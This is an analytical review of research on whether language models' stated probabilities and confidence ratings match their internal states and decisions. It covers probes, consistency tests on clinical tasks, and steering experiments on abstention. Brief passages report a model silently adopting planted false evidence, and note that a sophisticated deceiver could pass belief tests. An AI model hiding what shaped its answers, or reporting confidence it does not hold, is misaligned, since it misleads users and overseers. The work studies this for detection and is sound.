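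The researchers added a misleading article, written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 prompts. EF-8B adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81 percent of the questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5 percent. These 12 cases resemble the hint experiments.

A probe for correctness shifted in the same direction as the stated probability in 84 percent of all comparisons of both kinds, and in 79 percent of the 107 cases with unchanged reasoning. The researchers call the probe a lie detector. That seems too strong, partly because they measured changes in the reasoning by comparing the words and character sequences of the texts. A trace in which "likely" became "unlikely" would count as almost identical, even though the changed judgement appeared in it.

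Chance could also explain some of the 107 cases. Suppose that the probabilities in repeated replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two averages of three replies then has a standard deviation of about four points, and would exceed five points 22 percent of the time even if the article made no difference. The probe wouldn't identify such cases, because it reads activations from the reasoning. If the reasoning in one run happens to be more optimistic than in another, the probe's output and the stated probability can both rise. Their agreement is evidence that the activations contain information related to the stated probability, but weaker evidence that the missing article secretly changed the forecast.

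### Two tests of a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues ask whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states. Their method applies Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use without needing access to the model's activations. In one context, they describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that she has a certain condition. In a separate context, they give the same description and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

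Let x be the description, p the stated probability, a the decision, and θ the truth, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if she doesn't. If p contains everything relevant that the model knows about θ, its decision should reveal nothing more about θ to someone who already knows p:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p).

Take 100 patients for whom a model states a probability of 30 percent, and suppose that it diagnoses 40 of them and rules out the condition in the other 60:

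| Decision | Patients | Patients with the condition (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition diagnosed | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Condition ruled out | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients have the condition. It still fails the test, because the model's decisions distinguish patients whom its stated probabilities treat as identical. Someone who predicted 30 percent for everyone would have an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also knew the decisions could predict 60 percent for the first group and 10 percent for the second, with an error of

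0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.15,

which is 29 percent lower. Yamin and colleagues use this kind of reduction to measure how badly a model fails.

The second test checks whether decisions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let u(a, θ) be the value that the model places on decision a when the truth is θ, and let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0) be how much better the decision is when the patient has the condition. If q_a(p) is the chance that the model chooses a when it states p, then

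m(p) = the sum over all decisions of q_a(p) × dₐ

must never fall as p rises. Suppose a model can only diagnose the condition or rule it out, and diagnoses it in 10 percent of patients at p = 20 percent, in 40 percent at p = 40, and in 20 percent at p = 60. If diagnosing is worth more when the patient is ill, m falls at the last step. If it is worth less, m falls at the first. No preferences can make these choices consistent with the stated probabilities.

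The researchers don't assume particular preferences. They group the stated probabilities into five ranges and search for values of dₐ that make m rise from each range to the next. This makes the second test lenient. A model that diagnosed an illness less and less often as its stated probability rose would also pass, because its choices would fit perverse but consistent preferences.

Passing both tests means that the data could have come from an agent who believes the stated probabilities and acts nearly rationally on them. Formally, this agent picks the choice probabilities q that maximise

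the sum over all decisions of q_a × [p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0)] − C(q),

where C is a cost that allows for some randomness in its choices. The description x affects the agent's decisions only through p. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together capture everything that stated probabilities and decisions can reveal about whether such an agent is possible, unless one also assumes something about its preferences. They also acknowledge that passing wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

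### Results on four clinical tasks

Two of the tasks used real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used statistical models that a paediatrician had built for fever and for crying in infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, each on 200 cases per task with five repetitions:

| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the decision | Tasks where decisions clearly shifted consistently | Spread when asked again, in points | Typical change under a reworded prompt, in points |
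|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 10 | 22 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test because decisions had a statistically reliable link to outcomes after accounting for the stated probability. Knowing the decision clearly improved predictions in only eight of them. The effect was largest for Llama on diabetes, at about 30 percent, which is close to the invented example. It was also large on heart disease, averaging 16 percent across the four models, but small on fever, at 2 percent.

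Nine combinations clearly passed the second test, and six were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way. Only Llama on fever failed it. The models' decisions thus generally follow their stated probabilities, but also depend on something those probabilities leave out.

The stated probabilities may lack only precision. Suppose a model's internal estimate is 20 percent for some patients and 40 percent for others, but it says 30 percent for all of them. Its decisions will still reflect which patients it considers more at risk, so it will fail the first test, as would a doctor who rounds her estimates. Random variation in the reports has the same effect. The models' answers varied by about ten points when the researchers repeated the same question, so we would expect some failure even if a steadier internal estimate guided the decisions. Averaging several reports per patient would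 reduce this problem. Without this step, a failure shows that a single stated number is an incomplete report, but the model may still have a belief.

The reworded prompt told the model that its answer would be scored by squared error, which should not change an honest report. For the first three models in the table, the rewording changed the answers no more than repeating the original question would have. Llama's answers moved by 22 points, more than twice their ordinary variation. If an experimenter used only one wording, Llama's stated probability would largely reflect that wording.

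Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives the share of smokers in a group of patients as 50 percent, and the risk as 40 percent for smokers and 20 percent for the others, it should give the overall risk as 30 percent. All the models typically made larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical model trained on the data. Models that did well on the two decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model can use its stated probabilities fairly consistently even if they contradict each other.

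These experiments concern complete replies, but the first test would also work partway through a reasoning trace. Researchers could make the model give an answer and a probability on one branch, let it choose whether to stop or continue on another, and check whether that choice helps predict whether the forced answer is right. Koh and colleagues' results for QwQ-32B come close to such a test. Among the trial answers that DEER accepted as confident, about 42 percent were wrong when the model then resumed reasoning, compared with about 11 percent when it didn't. Whether the model resumed therefore provided information that DEER's confidence figure left out, although DEER's length limit may account for some of the errors.

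### What asking for confidence changes

In Croson's experiment, stating a prediction changed what human players did next. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether asking 30 models for their confidence affects their answers. The models answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a request to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Accuracy didn't change. In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the request lowered the average probability of the chosen option from 62 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, depending on the prompt. In instruction-tuned models, it had no significant effect.

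The equal accuracy is reassuring only about the effect of knowing that a rating will follow. The models answered before giving the rating, so the rating couldn't influence the answer, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model that has just written "confidence: 9" would reason differently from then on. Individual answers could also have changed without affecting accuracy, if the changes cancelled out.

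The ratings themselves were easier to disturb. Zhang and colleagues put a sentence before the questions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some sentences criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them, and some were nonsense, such as one about square circles that run faster than triangles:

| Added text | Average stated confidence, from 0 to 10 | Correlation with token probabilities |
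|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the model's token probabilities. The researchers conclude that the increase has no internal basis. The weaker correlation supports this only indirectly, because a correlation would stay the same if stated and internal confidence both rose by a fixed amount. Comparing average token probabilities with and without the remarks would test this more directly. The increases are also small, at most 0.4 points. But if the ratings reflected a stable internal state, it is hard to see why criticism and praise would both raise them. The instruction to match the internal probabilities had no significant effect on either measure.

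Even without such remarks, stated confidence was only weakly correlated with token probabilities. The correlation over individual questions averaged 0.135 across all models and tasks. Instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than base models, and many models rated nearly every answer 8 or more, so their ratings could do little to distinguish firm answers from doubtful ones. The high correlation in EF-32B between confidence stated with and without reasoning doesn't contradict this, because it compares two stated ratings, and a model could repeat its ratings reliably even if they had little to do with its token probabilities.

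Zhang and colleagues caution that token probabilities aren't the true measure of a model's uncertainty either. A low correlation shows that two readouts disagree, but it doesn't show which is closer to what the model believes. One way to make progress is to test which of them predicts what the model does.

### Does confidence guide what a model does?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer. In the first phase, four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate context, they showed each model its own answer and asked how confident it was. In the second phase, they added the option of not answering.

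GPT-4o, which had answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly in the first phase, now declined 56.6 percent of them. An increase of ten percentage points in its first-phase confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77 percent confidence. The question's difficulty, its topic and the availability of relevant information elsewhere predicted the model's choices much less well than confidence did. Confidence still left most of the variation in those choices unexplained.

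Since the researchers measured confidence before offering any option to decline, the later choice can't have influenced it. But a third factor could affect both. To test for a causal effect, they steered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2 percent of 500 new questions. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5 percent when steered toward low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered toward high confidence.

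The effect is large but hard to interpret because of how they built the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to answer instead of a judgement that the answer is right. If so, we would expect pushing along it to make the model answer. Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction avoids this problem because they derived it from stated ratings and then showed that it affected backtracking.

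Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the steering effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering, and 26 percent to a change in the rule the model uses to turn confidence into a decision. The first figure is close to true by definition. In this set-up, the model declines when declining has a higher probability than every answer, so shifting probability away from declining is almost the same as making the model decline less often.

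In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80 percent, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46 percent. Gemma rarely declined with the original wording. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it always decline at a threshold of 100 percent. So a model's decisions can depend on the wording of the request, just as its stated probabilities do, and a mismatch between the two doesn't show which is unreliable.

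The results for stated confidence are more relevant to forced answers. In all four models, stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the other measure. The two had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was the worse guide to whether an answer was correct. These results also suggest why Yamin and colleagues found that decisions contain extra information. If a model's choices depend partly on a confidence signal that its stated number doesn't reflect, and that signal is related to the truth, the stated number will fail their first test.

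Stated confidence also seems to have some basis in the model's state before anyone asks for it. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39 percent of the variation in the confidence Gemma later stated in a separate context, and 58 percent of the variation in its adjusted token probabilities. Probes on activations from the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, explained almost none of the variation. The request therefore can't be the only source of the rating, though the model might still construct the rating when asked, using information about how well the options fit the question.

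Most of these models answered without a long reasoning trace, so we don't know whether such a signal exists halfway through one. To find out, researchers could derive a confidence direction from stated ratings, as Cheng and colleagues did, and weaken it at a point in the trace before the model has proposed an answer. If the model then reasons for longer before answering, without being asked for a rating, the direction affects its behaviour. If only the ratings change, the direction probably reflects how the model reports confidence more than how it decides.
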